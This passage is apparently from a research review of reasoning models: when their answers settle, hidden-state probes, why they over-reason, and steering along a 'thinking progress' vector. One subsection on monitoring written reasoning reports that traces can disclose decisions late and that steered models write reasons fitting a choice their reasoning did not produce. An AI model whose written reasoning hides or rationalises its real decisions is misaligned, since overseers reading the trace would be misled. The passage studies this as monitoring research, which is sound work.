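Wang and Zhu interpret the gap to mean that the model knows the answer before it can state it, but free continuation doesn't support that conclusion, because the model may work out the answer in the new text. The same test applied to an empty trace would count many answers as settled before any reasoning, since Qwen3-32B solves 82% of these problems in a full run. The test measures how predictable success is from a partial trace, and success can be predictable even if the model hasn't started working out the answer.

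A forced answer can also include more reasoning than intended. Wei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Spinning Wheels*, found that when they cut thinking short in the middle of a solution, models often finished it in a longer response to the user. Boppana and colleagues prevent this by allowing only one token, but this makes the model more likely to return whatever value it was working with. In the second half of traces from the 14- and 32-billion-parameter distilled models, forced answering became less accurate even as the probe improved or held steady. Boppana and colleagues suspect that the forced answers relied too heavily on the calculation in progress.

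The model's own probabilities offer another measure. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, a different team from the one behind the correctness probes, studied short yes-or-no tasks such as deciding whether the sum of four numbers is even. At each token, they computed how likely Qwen3-4B-Instruct was to continue with a phrase meaning yes or a phrase meaning no:

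δ = log *P*(yes) − log *P*(no)

The researchers count the model as committed once δ favours its eventual answer by at least 2, which corresponds to 88% confidence, and continues to favour that answer until it is visible. On average, the model committed 17 to 31 tokens before the answer appeared, in responses where the answer came around token 37 to 54. On one task, where the model was right only 84% of the time, it also committed early to wrong answers. The measure depends on the phrases chosen, so the researchers do not treat it as a general measure of what the model believes.

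*When Does a Language Model Commit?* also points out that if a model always picks its most likely next token, restarting it from the middle of its own trace can't show when its answer was settled. The model reproduces the rest of the trace exactly, so the answer is the same from every starting point, however late the model works it out.

### Does a readable answer mean a settled one?

The early signal on MMLU could largely reflect first guesses that often match the final answer. If a model's first guess matched its final answer on 85 of 100 questions, a probe that read only the first guess would be 85% accurate at the start of the trace, even if the model had low confidence in every guess and used its reasoning to check it. The 41% of R1's MMLU traces with steadily high confidence are better evidence of early commitment than the probe's average accuracy. However, these traces were selected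 by their confidence over the whole trace, which excludes traces that began with high confidence and lost it later.

The early signal can also be less accurate than a direct answer. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* trained probes to predict Qwen3-32B's final answer from the first few tokens of its reasoning. The probes beat chance on commonsense and general-knowledge questions. But on almost all tasks, their predictions were right less often than the answers the model gave directly, without reasoning. The paper describes the early signal as a rough impression of the answer, not the result of a plan.

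The monitor's instructions may also widen the gap. Boppana and colleagues told it not to solve the question itself and to make no prediction when in doubt. These instructions suit a test of what the text discloses, but the probe can benefit from R1's ability to answer the question while the monitor cannot use its own. Without these restrictions, a monitor could probably predict many of R1's answers to easy questions from the question alone. The text would still disclose those answers late, but the delay would hide little from an informed reader.

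A probe may also detect which option the model is about to mention. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on artificial puzzles with several named candidates. They used Qwen3.5-4B with thinking off, so the reasoning was part of its ordinary response. They took the hidden state just before the first mention of a wrong candidate, at a point where the right one had not yet appeared, and trained two probes of the same design on it:

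| What the probe predicts | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate mentioned next | 96.6% | 23.4% |
| The final answer | 22.1% | 18.6% |

The probes could read the final answer only as the model was about to write it. Probe accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the answer appeared in the conclusion, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before. Llama-3.1-8B gave a similar result at the positions before wrong candidates. The probes can detect a strong artificial signal for the final answer added to the hidden states, but they might miss a weak signal or one in a different form.

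Han and colleagues got the opposite result on MMLU, using Qwen3-8B with thinking on and an attention-pooling probe over the whole trace so far, as Boppana and colleagues had done. The final-answer probe beat a constant guess by 63 percentage points, compared with 23 points for a probe that predicted the next option mentioned. The final-answer probe could predict the answer before the trace had mentioned any option letter. When the model answered wrongly, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the right answer only 12%, so it was not just detecting the right answer. The two experiments differ in model, task, probe and positions, so it is unclear which difference reversed the result.

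An earlier attempt to find the early signal in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B failed. A probe applied a quarter of the way through the model's traces correctly predicted the letter of its final answer 29% of the time, compared with 27% for always choosing the most common letter. The probe received only 64 tokens at a time, so it may have missed earlier tokens that carried the answer.

Changing hidden states gives some evidence that models use these signals. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) removed the direction associated with the answer token from hidden states at four depths. This changed whether the answer was correct in up to 23% to 55% of cases, depending on the model and task. The result shows that the direction matters for producing the answer, but not how early the model settled on it, because a model needs some such direction to write any answer.

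The tool-calling experiment gives more direct evidence of an early decision. Esakkiraja and colleagues steered models along the direction that predicted a tool call and reversed 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and test. When a decision changed, the model often justified the new choice in the reasoning that followed. This fits the tool-selection results of Datta and colleagues, where the forced answer almost never changed. But choosing a tool may require little reasoning, so the result may not apply to long calculations.

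### Tasks where the reasoning does the work

On some tasks the model cannot settle its answer early because it needs to write out the steps to reach it. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* includes a parity task, in which the model must say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Models did little better than chance without written reasoning. When they wrote out their reasoning, the probe stayed at chance until the count was complete. For a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on such tasks, the probe gave the final answer a probability of 0.51 after the second-to-last digit and 0.97 after the last one. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 0.51 and 0.94.

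Parity is an extreme case, since the last digit can always reverse the answer. Most questions allow a useful guess before the reasoning is finished. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) gave models increasing portions of their own traces and measured the probability of each model's eventual answer. For nearly all the models, this probability rose on average as more of the trace was supplied. This is evidence that the models use their reasoning, although the average can rise even if many individual answers were settled from the start.

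The difference between easy and hard questions on R1 therefore fits both sets of findings. R1 can often recall an MMLU answer before it reasons, but on GPQA it gains much of the information it needs while reasoning. Whether reasoning is performative thus depends on both the model and the question.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that a probe with a linear readout can reliably detect the point at which a model settles on an answer from its hidden states, and that detection is more reliable in later layers.

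### What this means for monitoring written reasoning

Some safety proposals rely on a person or a second model reading the trace for bad intentions or faulty logic. Boppana and colleagues warn that such a reader may learn of a decision late, because training mainly rewards models for right answers and gives them little reason to state a conclusion early. They suggest monitoring hidden states alongside the text. The text should be most informative on hard tasks, where the model needs the written steps to reach its answer. It is less reliable for choices a model can make before it starts writing, and the steering results on tool calls show that a model can write reasons to fit a choice that its written reasoning did not produce.

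## Why do models keep reasoning after the answer is settled?

In the ages example from the first section, Qwen3-32B wrote another 548 tokens after its forced answer had settled on 109. Such reasoning has three main possible explanations, and more than one could be true. The decision to stop may not use the information about correctness that probes find in hidden states. Training may reward right answers without rewarding short traces. Or further checking may help often enough to be worthwhile, since nobody can tell that an answer has settled until the trace is complete.

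### What triggers the end of a trace

A 2026 forum post examined what gives the end-of-thinking token a high score in Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K problems. The author first looked for the earliest point in the trace where cutting off the reasoning and forcing an answer gave the right one, and where every later cut did too. This point came about halfway through the trace for most solved problems according to the post's summary, but at a median of about 30% of the way through according to its main text.

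Each layer adds an attention update and a feed-forward update to the hidden state, so the score of any token splits into a sum. Apart from a final rescaling,

*score* = **u** · **h**₀ + Σ **u** · **a**ₗ + Σ **u** · **f**ₗ

Here **u** is the token's weight vector in the output layer, **h**₀ is the vector that enters the first layer, and **a**ₗ and **f**ₗ are the attention and feed-forward updates from layer *l*. When the model ended its trace, the feed-forward update of layer 27 of 28 supplied about 40% of the end-of-thinking token's score. Eight components, mostly feed-forward updates, supplied 71%. Attention contributed little directly, but it could still matter, because feed-forward layers can use information from earlier tokens only after attention has moved it to the current position.

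The score did not build up gradually. It stayed far below the score of the leading token even after the answer had settled, then jumped in a single step when the model wrote its final answer sentence. To find out what the jump depends on, the author inserted sentences such as "So the final answer is 723" into the middle of traces and recorded how often the end-of-thinking token became the most likely next token:

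| Inserted sentence | Model would stop |
|---|---|
| The model's own correct answer, after it had settled | 94% |
| The same sentence with a different number | 8% |
| The model's own correct answer, before it had settled | 16% |
| The answer to a different problem | 19% |
| A random sentence that gives no answer | 0% |

The author concludes that the model stops right after it states an answer that matches the one it has computed internally. On this account, models overthink because nothing makes them write their answer down early.

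The inserted answer clearly has to agree with something for the trace to end, but this could be the text of the trace rather than a value the model computed internally. Once the answer has settled, the trace may already contain it, and a different number would then contradict what the model has written. The test also used only correct answers, so it cannot separate agreement from correctness. Inserting the wrong answer that a failing trace is heading toward would separate them. If that also ended the trace, the decision to stop would depend on agreement alone.

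Indirect evidence suggests that the correctness of an answer has little effect on how long a model keeps reasoning after settling on it. In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) forced an answer every 2,048 tokens in Qwen3.5-9B's traces for 1,276 hard problems. In traces that finished with a right answer, 65% of the reasoning came after the answer had settled, compared with 59% in traces that finished with a wrong one. If the model stopped sooner when its hidden states marked an answer as right, the share should be lower for right answers. The comparison is loose, though, because the wrong answers come from harder problems.

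In the forum study, switching off the four most important feed-forward layers at the ends of sentences left the model unable to stop, though its text remained coherent. Copying the hidden state from the real stopping point to the end of an earlier sentence made the model stop in about 99% of cases.

Steering had a much weaker effect than copying the full state. No single direction made the model stop at the end of an ordinary sentence, and the best one recovered only about 20% of the effect of copying. Steering worked when the model was already close to stopping, such as just after stating an answer, and strong steering could partly override the check on the number. A linear probe may therefore detect correctness in a hidden state even when adding a single vector does not make the model stop.

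The author found the same pattern, at a similar relative depth, in Qwen3-8B and in the 24-billion-parameter Magistral-Small on MATH-500 problems. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead points to attention heads. In a model trained on a number puzzle, switching off as few as three heads could disable its self-checking. The two findings are compatible if attention makes the comparison and late feed-forward layers turn the result into a decision to stop.

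Lorup's data support the claim that models state their answers late. He searched the traces for explicit statements such as "the answer is" and took the first one after which every such statement gave the final answer. Only 30% to 61% of traces had one before the end, depending on the model and problem set, and 5% to 11% of reasoning tokens came after it. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that models sometimes discard a correct answer supplied to them and resume thinking, which fits the 16% result for answers inserted too early.

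But models do not always stop reasoning once they state the answer. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, give a trace in which GPT-OSS-20B looks for the inverse of 997 modulo 1000. The model derives 333, confirms it by multiplication, and presents it as its final answer twice. It then works the answer out again by another method and presents it a third time before stopping. The traces that Zhang and colleagues split for their correctness probes also contained about six intermediate answers each on MATH. Late statements can therefore explain only part of the extra reasoning, and how much they explain may differ between model families.

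### Does the model sense that it is done?

In *SyncThink*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) tracked how the end-of-thinking token ranked among all possible next tokens in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In the example they describe, the token falls below 10,000th place as the reasoning begins, recovers to about 1,000th, moves between 100th and 1,000th while the model checks its work, and reaches first place only at the end.

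Li and colleagues then combined many traces on BBH, a set of difficult symbolic and logical tasks. Once models had written about 60% of a trace, their forced answers were almost as accurate as their final ones, yet the median rank of the end-of-thinking token was still near 1,000. They call this delay cognitive lag.

Two features of the measurement may make the gap look larger than it is. In the middle of a sentence, hundreds of ordinary words are better continuations than ending the trace, so a low rank for ending it there is weak evidence about whether the model is ready to stop. Reasoning also improved accuracy only slightly on these tasks. The smallest Qwen-based model answered 61.2% of BBH questions correctly without reasoning and 65.9% with a full trace, so answers forced at any point in the trace could not have been much less accurate than its final ones.

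*ThinkBrake* (2025) assumes that the model does give a warning. It compares the end-of-thinking token with the most likely alternative at the end of each sentence, on the premise that the gap between them narrows as useful reasoning runs out:

log *P*(most likely other token) − log *P*(end of thinking)

This could be true at the ends of sentences even if the median rank over all tokens stays low. It is harder to reconcile with the forum study, where the score stayed far behind until the model wrote its answer.

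A stronger claim comes from Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*. They argue that models do know when to stop, but that ordinary sampling hides it because it picks one token at a time. Their search instead keeps several partial traces and ranks them by average log-probability per token:

Φ = (1/*k*) Σᵢ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | question and earlier tokens)

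On 100 MATH-500 problems, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was right 84% of the time with ordinary sampling and used an average of 3,126 reasoning tokens. A search that kept four partial traces raised accuracy to 92% and reduced the average to 2,213 tokens. As the search grew wider, the end-of-thinking token consistently ranked first among the candidates whenever it appeared.

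However, the search finds a different trace instead of ending the same one sooner. It shows that the model gives some short solutions a high probability, but not that a model halfway through a long trace detects that it has finished. The result is also compatible with the forum study, since the answer probably appears earlier in a concise solution.

### What training rewards

Many reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning that rewards a right final answer. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several traces for each question and compares their rewards:

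*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of *R*) / standard deviation of *R*

The advantage *A*ᵢ determines whether training makes trace *i* more or less likely. If two of four traces are right, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Every token in a right trace gets the same +1. If the model reached the answer after 500 tokens and then checked it for another 500, training reinforces the checking as much as the solution.

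Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, looked for this effect while training Qwen3-4B-Base with rewards only for correctness and format. Words associated with checking became more common both before and after the first correct answer in a trace. Correct traces also repeated their final answer more often than incorrect traces for the same question, so checking was correlated with reward.

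The result of that second comparison may have another cause. Wei and colleagues count repetitions from the first appearance of a trace's final answer, so a wrong trace that changes its answer near the end has little room to repeat the new one, regardless of how checking affects success.

Shared credit within a trace also cannot explain all of the extra reasoning. If all the traces for a question are right, their rewards are equal and every advantage is zero, so the question does not directly push traces to be longer or shorter. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) followed questions that a model answered correctly every time at the start of GRPO training, and its traces for them still grew longer. The paper's explanation is that hard questions teach the model to write words such as "wait" and "however" more often on all questions. These words tend to start a new stretch of reasoning, even when the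 question does not need it.

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, make a more general argument. They prove that if the reward depends only on the answer and ignores length, no finite expected stopping time is optimal. An invented example shows why this can happen. Suppose the chance of a right answer after *t* thousand tokens is

*P*(*t*) = 1 − 0.5ᵗ

The fourth thousand tokens raise the chance of a correct answer by 6.25 percentage points, and the fifth by 3.1. Every further thousand adds something, so a model with no length penalty always gains by continuing. If each thousand tokens reduces the reward by 0.05, the fifth thousand loses more reward than it adds, and the model should stop after four. Zhai and colleagues therefore recommend subtracting a penalty proportional to length from the reward.

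The conclusion assumes that more reasoning always improves accuracy. If accuracy stops rising at some point, stopping there earns the same reward as continuing. If further reasoning starts to turn right answers into wrong ones, stopping is better even without a penalty. The theorem therefore better explains why training may fail to discourage long traces than why traces grow.

Zhai and colleagues also measured how much reasoning came after the first step at which the model would answer correctly if forced to answer. In correct traces from four models on GSM8K and MATH-500, 61% to 93% of the steps came after this point. GPT-4o-mini needed more of the same text to answer correctly. When it answered from Qwen3-30B-Thinking's traces on MATH-500, the share of steps after this point fell from 91% to 31%. Much of the reasoning that Qwen3 could do without therefore contained information that GPT-4o-mini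 needed. Qwen3 may have been able to solve these problems with hardly any reasoning.

If training habits cause the extra reasoning, different training should remove it. Lorup tested this by having Qwen3.5-9B solve each training problem four times, then fine-tuning it on the two shortest correct solutions for each problem. The fine-tuning data also included a small share of texts in which the model had read its four attempts and derived the answer again. After two rounds, the new model used about a third fewer tokens than the original on 8,983 new problems, with reasoning limited to 32,000 tokens. Its accuracy was 82.0%, versus 82.2% for the original.

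Most of the saving came from reasoning after the answer had settled:

| Average reasoning tokens on 3,551 problems | Original | Retrained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer settles | 5,137 | 4,538 | −12% |
| After the answer settles | 7,506 | 3,692 | −51% |

The later part accounts for 86% of the tokens saved. A model can therefore learn from its own examples to drop much of this reasoning, without a probe or stopping rule. The experiment shows that the habit is not necessary for accuracy at this limit, but it does not show that the original training reward produced the habit. The same recipe shortened the traces of Olmo-3-7B-Think, which already wrote much less, by only 1% to 4%.

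### When further reasoning loses a right answer

Reasoning past a right answer can do more than waste tokens. Nguyen and colleagues replayed recorded traces from five models and applied several early-stopping methods to each. Whenever one method stopped and gave a right answer, they checked the answers from methods that stopped later in the same trace. If three methods stopped later and one of them gave a wrong answer, the error rate for that starting point is 1/3. Averages for four of the models were:

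| Test set | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.5-9B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 0.83% | 9.63% | 3.99% | 1.40% |
| MATH-500 | 3.62% | 5.22% | 3.74% | 1.57% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 13.33% | 19.46% | 5.95% | 17.34% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 9.66% | 8.60% | 8.28% | 17.90% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 10.05% | 12.48% | 12.96% | 13.11% |

For three of the four models, later stops fail far more often on GPQA-Diamond than on either mathematics set. Guessing could explain part of this. A model can guess correctly early on a four-option question, then switch to a better-informed but wrong answer, which would appear in the table as losing a right answer. A lucky guess is very unlikely on AIME, where answers are whole numbers up to 999.

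Reversals can also occur by chance because the models sample their answers at random. Nguyen and colleagues therefore ran a second test at randomly chosen positions, sampling eight answers at each. For every pair of positions in a trace, they measured how much the success rate fell from the earlier position to the later one, counting any rise as zero, and then averaged the results.

Suppose the success rates at three positions are 6/8, 4/8 and 8/8. The rate falls only between the first and second positions, by 0.25, so the average fall over the three pairs of positions is 0.083. To estimate how much of this average could come from noise, the researchers find the closest sequence of success rates that never falls, here 5/8, 5/8 and 8/8, and simulate new answers from it. In this example, chance alone produces an average fall of about 0.03, which leaves about 0.05 unexplained.

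Across the settings tested, the falls exceeded the amount expected from noise by 1.17 percentage points on average, and by 3.55 points for GPT-OSS-20B on TruthfulQA. So some right answers are lost for reasons other than sampling noise, but the average effect is small. It may be even smaller, because the correction probably leaves some noise in. The researchers fit the never-falling sequence to the same noisy answers, so it tends to rise even where the true success rate is flat, and a rising sequence produces fewer falls by chance.

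Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, report much higher rates. They force an answer after every line of a trace and look for the first right one. If the final answer is also right, they call the remaining reasoning verbose overthinking. If the final answer is wrong, they call it harmful overthinking. Most of their experiments use models that take images as well as text, but they also tested two models on text-only questions:

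| Model and questions | Right without reasoning | Right after full trace | Harmful overthinking | Right at some point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Intern-S1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 20.3% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 33.3% | 91.7% |
| Intern-S1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 33.3% | 72.2% |

The last column is the accuracy a model would have if it always stopped at its first right answer, which would require the answer key. It equals the sum of the two columns before it, apart from rounding.

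On GPQA, guessing could produce a harmful rate as high as the observed 22.1%. Qwen3 finished with a wrong answer on 44.2% of the questions. If its forced answers on those questions had earlier included one other option at random, that option would have been right a third of the time, giving a harmful rate of 14.7%. With two other options, the rate would be 29.5%. Each trace had more than 100 lines, so the forced answer had many chances to change.

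Caldarella and colleagues argue that guessing is not the main cause. In their image experiments, harmful cases made up 24% of the free-form questions that the model got right at some point, compared with 11% of the multiple-choice ones, where lucky guesses are easier. The free-form questions may have been harder, though, which would leave more traces with a wrong final answer. Guessing also does not explain the AIME results well.

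The two studies still differ greatly on AIME, partly because they count different things. Caldarella and colleagues need only one correct forced answer among hundreds of lines, even if the model would have dropped that answer a line later. Nguyen and colleagues start from points where a stopping method marked the trace as ready, and measure how often later stops fail. Their rates are closer to the risk of continuing from an answer that looks finished.

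### When further reasoning repairs a wrong answer

Reasoning also turns wrong answers into right ones, and this effect is larger on average. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) cut traces from Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models at fixed percentages of their length, and accuracy generally rose as the models received more of the trace. In the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B answered 38.1% of mathematics and science questions correctly without reasoning and 82.4% with full traces. Using the answer key to choose the shortest successful length for each question gave 89.4%. Perfect stopping would therefore have added 7 percentage points to the 44 gained from full traces.

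The early-stopping experiment by Caldarella and colleagues also gives evidence of repair. They ended traces once the forced answer had stayed the same for five consecutive steps. This cut the average length from 17.2 to 8.9 steps, but the rate of harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. Early stopping can turn a trace into a case of harmful overthinking only if the trace had a right answer, lost it before the stop, and would have recovered it by the end. If both rates come from the same traces, at least 8.3% of them recovered a right answer this way.

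Even an answer that has stayed the same for thousands of tokens may be wrong and later change. Lorup stopped Qwen3.5-9B's traces as soon as three consecutive forced answers, taken 2,048 tokens apart, agreed. Accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points from 73.2% on the hard problems, and by 2.4 points on a broader, easier set. On at least 9.2% of the hard problems, the model would have replaced a wrong answer that looked stable with a right one if it had kept reasoning.

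Checking can still help in the longest traces. On the hard problems, 213 of Qwen3.5-9B's traces reached the 32,000-token limit. When Lorup let them continue to 80,000 tokens, the model solved 32 more problems than it had with forced answers at the limit. His retrained model gained only 11 from the same extension and solved 25 fewer of the 1,276 problems than the original, with a 95% interval from 1 to 49. Fifteen of those 25 were among the 279 competition mathematics problems. The retrained model had solved almost as many problems as the original at 32,000 tokens, so a comparison at that limit alone would have missed the accuracy lost through its shorter reasoning.

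## Can a model be steered to finish sooner along its progress direction?

Lorup shortened reasoning traces by retraining the model. Eisenstadt and colleagues tried to shorten them without changing any weights, by adding a multiple of the thinking progress vector to the hidden states as the model reasons. They call this overclocking. They expected it to make the model reason more briefly and decisively, and took the result as a test of whether the model uses its progress signal.

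### Adding the thinking progress vector

Predicted progress is θ · **h**, where θ is the thinking progress vector and **h** the last layer's hidden state. At every token, Eisenstadt and colleagues replace **h** with **h** + αθ, where α sets the strength. The new prediction is

θ · (**h** + αθ) = θ · **h** + α‖θ‖²

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with θ = (0.03, −0.04) and **h** = (10, 5). Predicted progress is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. Adding αθ with α = 100 changes the hidden state to (13, 1) and predicted progress to 0.39 − 0.04 = 0.35. The rise of 0.25 is α times the squared length of θ, or 100 × (0.0009 + 0.0016). It is the same at every token, so a prediction of 0.90 would become 1.15.

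The researchers add the vector after all the attention layers, so it cannot alter the information those layers store about each token for use at later tokens. The vector directly affects only the choice of the next token, and it influences later steps only through the tokens already chosen.

### More answers in time, and more wrong ones

Eisenstadt and colleagues tested the method on 420 MATH-500 problems under fixed token limits. An answer counted only if the model wrote it in the requested format before the limit. They compared steering with a prompt asking for brevity and with sampling five responses and keeping the shortest. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave these numbers of correct answers:

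| Method | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 36 | 154 | 278 |
| Shortest of five responses | 54 | 146 | 294 |
| Prompt for brevity | 53 | 211 | 316 |
| Steering, α = 100 | 100 | 201 | 284 |
| Prompt and steering, α = 100 | 148 | 256 | 300 |

At 512 tokens, the unsteered model answered only 38 of the 420 problems before the limit cut it off. Steering helps mainly by getting more answers written in time, and the benefit shrinks as the limit grows. At 2,048 tokens, steering added only 6 correct answers, and the combined method did worse than the prompt alone. On 300 GSM8K problems, steering raised correct answers from 12 to 36 at 256 tokens and from 221 to 245 at 512, but made no difference at 1,024.

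At 512 tokens, adding steering with α = 5 to the prompt raised the number of correct answers from 53 to 123, while α = 100 gave 148. The large gain at α = 5 is hard to explain by steering strength and may reflect some other difference between the runs.

Eisenstadt and colleagues say that the extra correct answers come without a higher error rate. Their tables give the number of problems answered as well as the number answered correctly, and the difference is the number of wrong answers:

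| Wrong answers (share of answers given) | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2 (5%) | 2 (1%) | 2 (1%) |
| Prompt for brevity | 6 (10%) | 3 (1%) | 5 (2%) |
| Steering, α = 100 | 6 (6%) | 12 (6%) | 12 (4%) |
| Prompt and steering, α = 100 | 12 (8%) | 34 (12%) | 37 (11%) |

The claim holds at 512 tokens but not at the higher limits. Part of the rise in the error rate may be harmless, because a faster model may attempt hard problems on which it would otherwise have run out of tokens. But at 2,048 tokens, adding steering to the prompt produced 16 more answers in total and 32 more wrong ones, so the model failed to solve at least 16 problems that it had solved with the prompt alone. The drop of 16 correct answers could be chance, but the rise in wrong answers from 5 to 37 is too large for that.

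### Weaker results on the Llama model

Steering did less for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The next table gives its correct answers on the same 420 problems:

| Method | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6 | 47 | 112 |
| Prompt for brevity | 50 | 107 | 153 |
| Steering, α = 100 | 26 | 70 | 102 |
| Prompt and steering, α = 100 | 91 | 124 | 142 |

Steering alone did worse than the prompt at every limit, and at 2,048 tokens it did worse than no steering. Combining the two methods at that limit gave 50 wrong answers out of 192 (26%), compared with 19 of 172 (11%) for the prompt alone. This model often doesn't use the required answer format, so the counts understate how many problems it solved.

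Steering toward the end of the trace could also leave fewer responses finished. On GSM8K with a limit of 1,024 tokens, 273 of 300 responses ended on their own with the prompt alone, but only 211 did when steering was added. Eisenstadt and colleagues report that steering cut the average length from about 500 tokens to under 350 for the same model, prompt and dataset. They describe this length as the tokens needed to complete an answer, so the average may leave out responses that never finished.

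*Adaptive Overclocking* (2025) repeated the experiment with the same two models. On 420 MATH-500 problems, Qwen-32B's correct answers rose from 1 to 8 at 512 tokens and from 75 to 95 at 1,024. The starting scores were far lower than in the original study, but the relative gain at 1,024 tokens was similar (27%, compared with 31% in the original).

The Llama model was sensitive to steering strength. On GSM8K at 1,024 tokens, α = 50 raised its correct answers from 174 to 192, but α = 100 reduced them to 86. On SVAMP, a set of elementary word problems, correct answers rose from 185 to 202 at α = 50 and fell to 68 at α = 100. Most of the loss came from problems the model left unanswered. Small differences in either paper deserve little weight, since both papers have a table entry that lists more correct answers than total answers.

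### A fixed bias on the next token

Eisenstadt and colleagues conclude that the progress vector is an active control signal in the model's computation and not just a correlate of progress. But the place where they add it allows a simpler explanation. The output layer gives each token *v* a score by multiplying the final hidden state by that token's weight vector **u**ᵥ. After steering, the score is

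**u**ᵥ · (**h** + αθ) = **u**ᵥ · **h** + α **u**ᵥ · θ

The first term is the original score. The second does not depend on **h**, so each token gets the same bonus or penalty at every step, wherever the model is in its reasoning. For any two tokens *v* and *w*, the ratio of their probabilities changes by a constant factor:

*P*′(*v*)/*P*′(*w*) = *P*(*v*)/*P*(*w*) × exp(α(**u**ᵥ − **u**ᵥᵥ) · θ), where **u**ᵥᵥ is the weight vector of *w*

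If **u** · θ is 0.01 for "so" and −0.01 for "wait", setting α = 100 raises the score of "so" by 1 and lowers that of "wait" by 1. This multiplies the probability of "so" relative to "wait" by about 7.4 at every token.

Models also normalise the final hidden state before the output layer. Adding the vector before this step rescales the original scores and makes the vector's effect vary in size from token to token, but the pattern of favoured and disfavoured tokens stays the same.

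No later layer can use the raised progress value. Steering could therefore shorten traces by making words typical of brisk reasoning more likely, even if the model does not use an internal estimate of progress. The vector's fit to position does not rule this out, because the regression may rely on words typical of early or late parts of a trace.

The printed examples fit this explanation. In all four comparisons that Eisenstadt and colleagues show in full, the unsteered trace begins with "Okay, so". Two of the steered traces begin with "To" and one starts directly on the problem. These three are 202 to 293 tokens long. The fourth steered trace still begins with "Okay, so" and is 806 tokens long.

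A single opening word can make a model finish sooner without any steering. In *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025) made R1-Distill-Qwen-32B begin its reasoning with "To". Averaged over mathematics, science and programming tests, its responses became 3.3 times shorter, but it kept only 68% of its original accuracy.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a vector, also added at the last layer, that made Qwen2.5-Math-7B more accurate. Multiplying the vector by the output weights showed that it favoured the token "To" most, and its effect was concentrated on the first token of the response. Adding "To" to the prompt recovered about three quarters of the vector's accuracy gain. The progress vector may not work this way, since it was fitted to progress rather than trained for accuracy.

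Steering could also favour the token that ends the trace. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) steered R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with vectors that control reasoning length, and found that they changed the end-of-thinking token's score much more than other tokens' scores.

### Controls that could settle the question

One control is to add random vectors with the same norm as αθ. If they shortened traces as much as αθ does, the effect would not depend on the direction. If they did not, the direction would matter, but αθ could still be shortening traces by favouring certain words rather than by changing a progress estimate. Random vectors cannot rule this out because each favours an arbitrary set of words.

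A token bias is a better control, but copying the bonus α **u**ᵥ · θ for every token would not be a useful comparison, because it would reproduce the intervention apart from normalisation. It would be more useful to derive the bias from text alone, for example from how much more often each word appears late in traces than early, and scale it to change the model's next-token probabilities as much as steering does on average. If this bias shortened traces just as well at the same accuracy, the hidden-state regression would have added nothing. Researchers could also remove from θ whatever affects a short list of words, such as "wait", "okay" and the end-of-thinking token, and test whether the rest still shortens traces.

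Neither Eisenstadt and colleagues nor *Adaptive Overclocking* reports a random-vector control or a token-bias control. Even if steering outperformed both controls, an edit after the last layer could not show whether the model's own layers use progress. Testing that requires adding the vector at an earlier layer, so that later layers can process it.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found that how well a vector steers a model to backtrack depends on the layer it comes from. A vector from layer 10 had a strong effect without directly favouring backtracking words, while vectors from later layers favoured those words directly but steered less effectively.

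Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026), in *The Halt Vector*, come closest to the missing experiment. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, they averaged the hidden states after the model had become confident of the right answer's first token, then subtracted the average hidden state before that point. The resulting direction, like the thinking progress vector, separates late positions from early ones. They added it at layer 18, so it could affect the computation in the nine remaining layers, including their attention.

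Stronger steering gave shorter traces, with a correlation of −0.82 on 64 problems. A push of 10% of the average hidden-state size shortened generation by 31%, but accuracy fell from 72% to about 56%. An equally strong push along an unrelated control direction, one associated with being on the right track in a guessing game, had almost no effect on length, though this comparison was run at an earlier layer.

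They tested random directions differently, by training the model to produce the steered hidden states. Training toward the halt vector cut reasoning on the training problems by 25%, while training toward a random vector of equal size lengthened it by 10%. So direction matters in this model, but the experiment had no token-bias control, so it can't show whether the later layers use the vector as a sign of progress or turn it into a preference for certain words.

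Both accounts are consistent with the forum study's finding that no single direction made Qwen3-1.7B stop mid-trace. Constant steering can shorten a trace by changing how the model reasons, without making it stop at any particular point.

### Steering only when a signal calls for it

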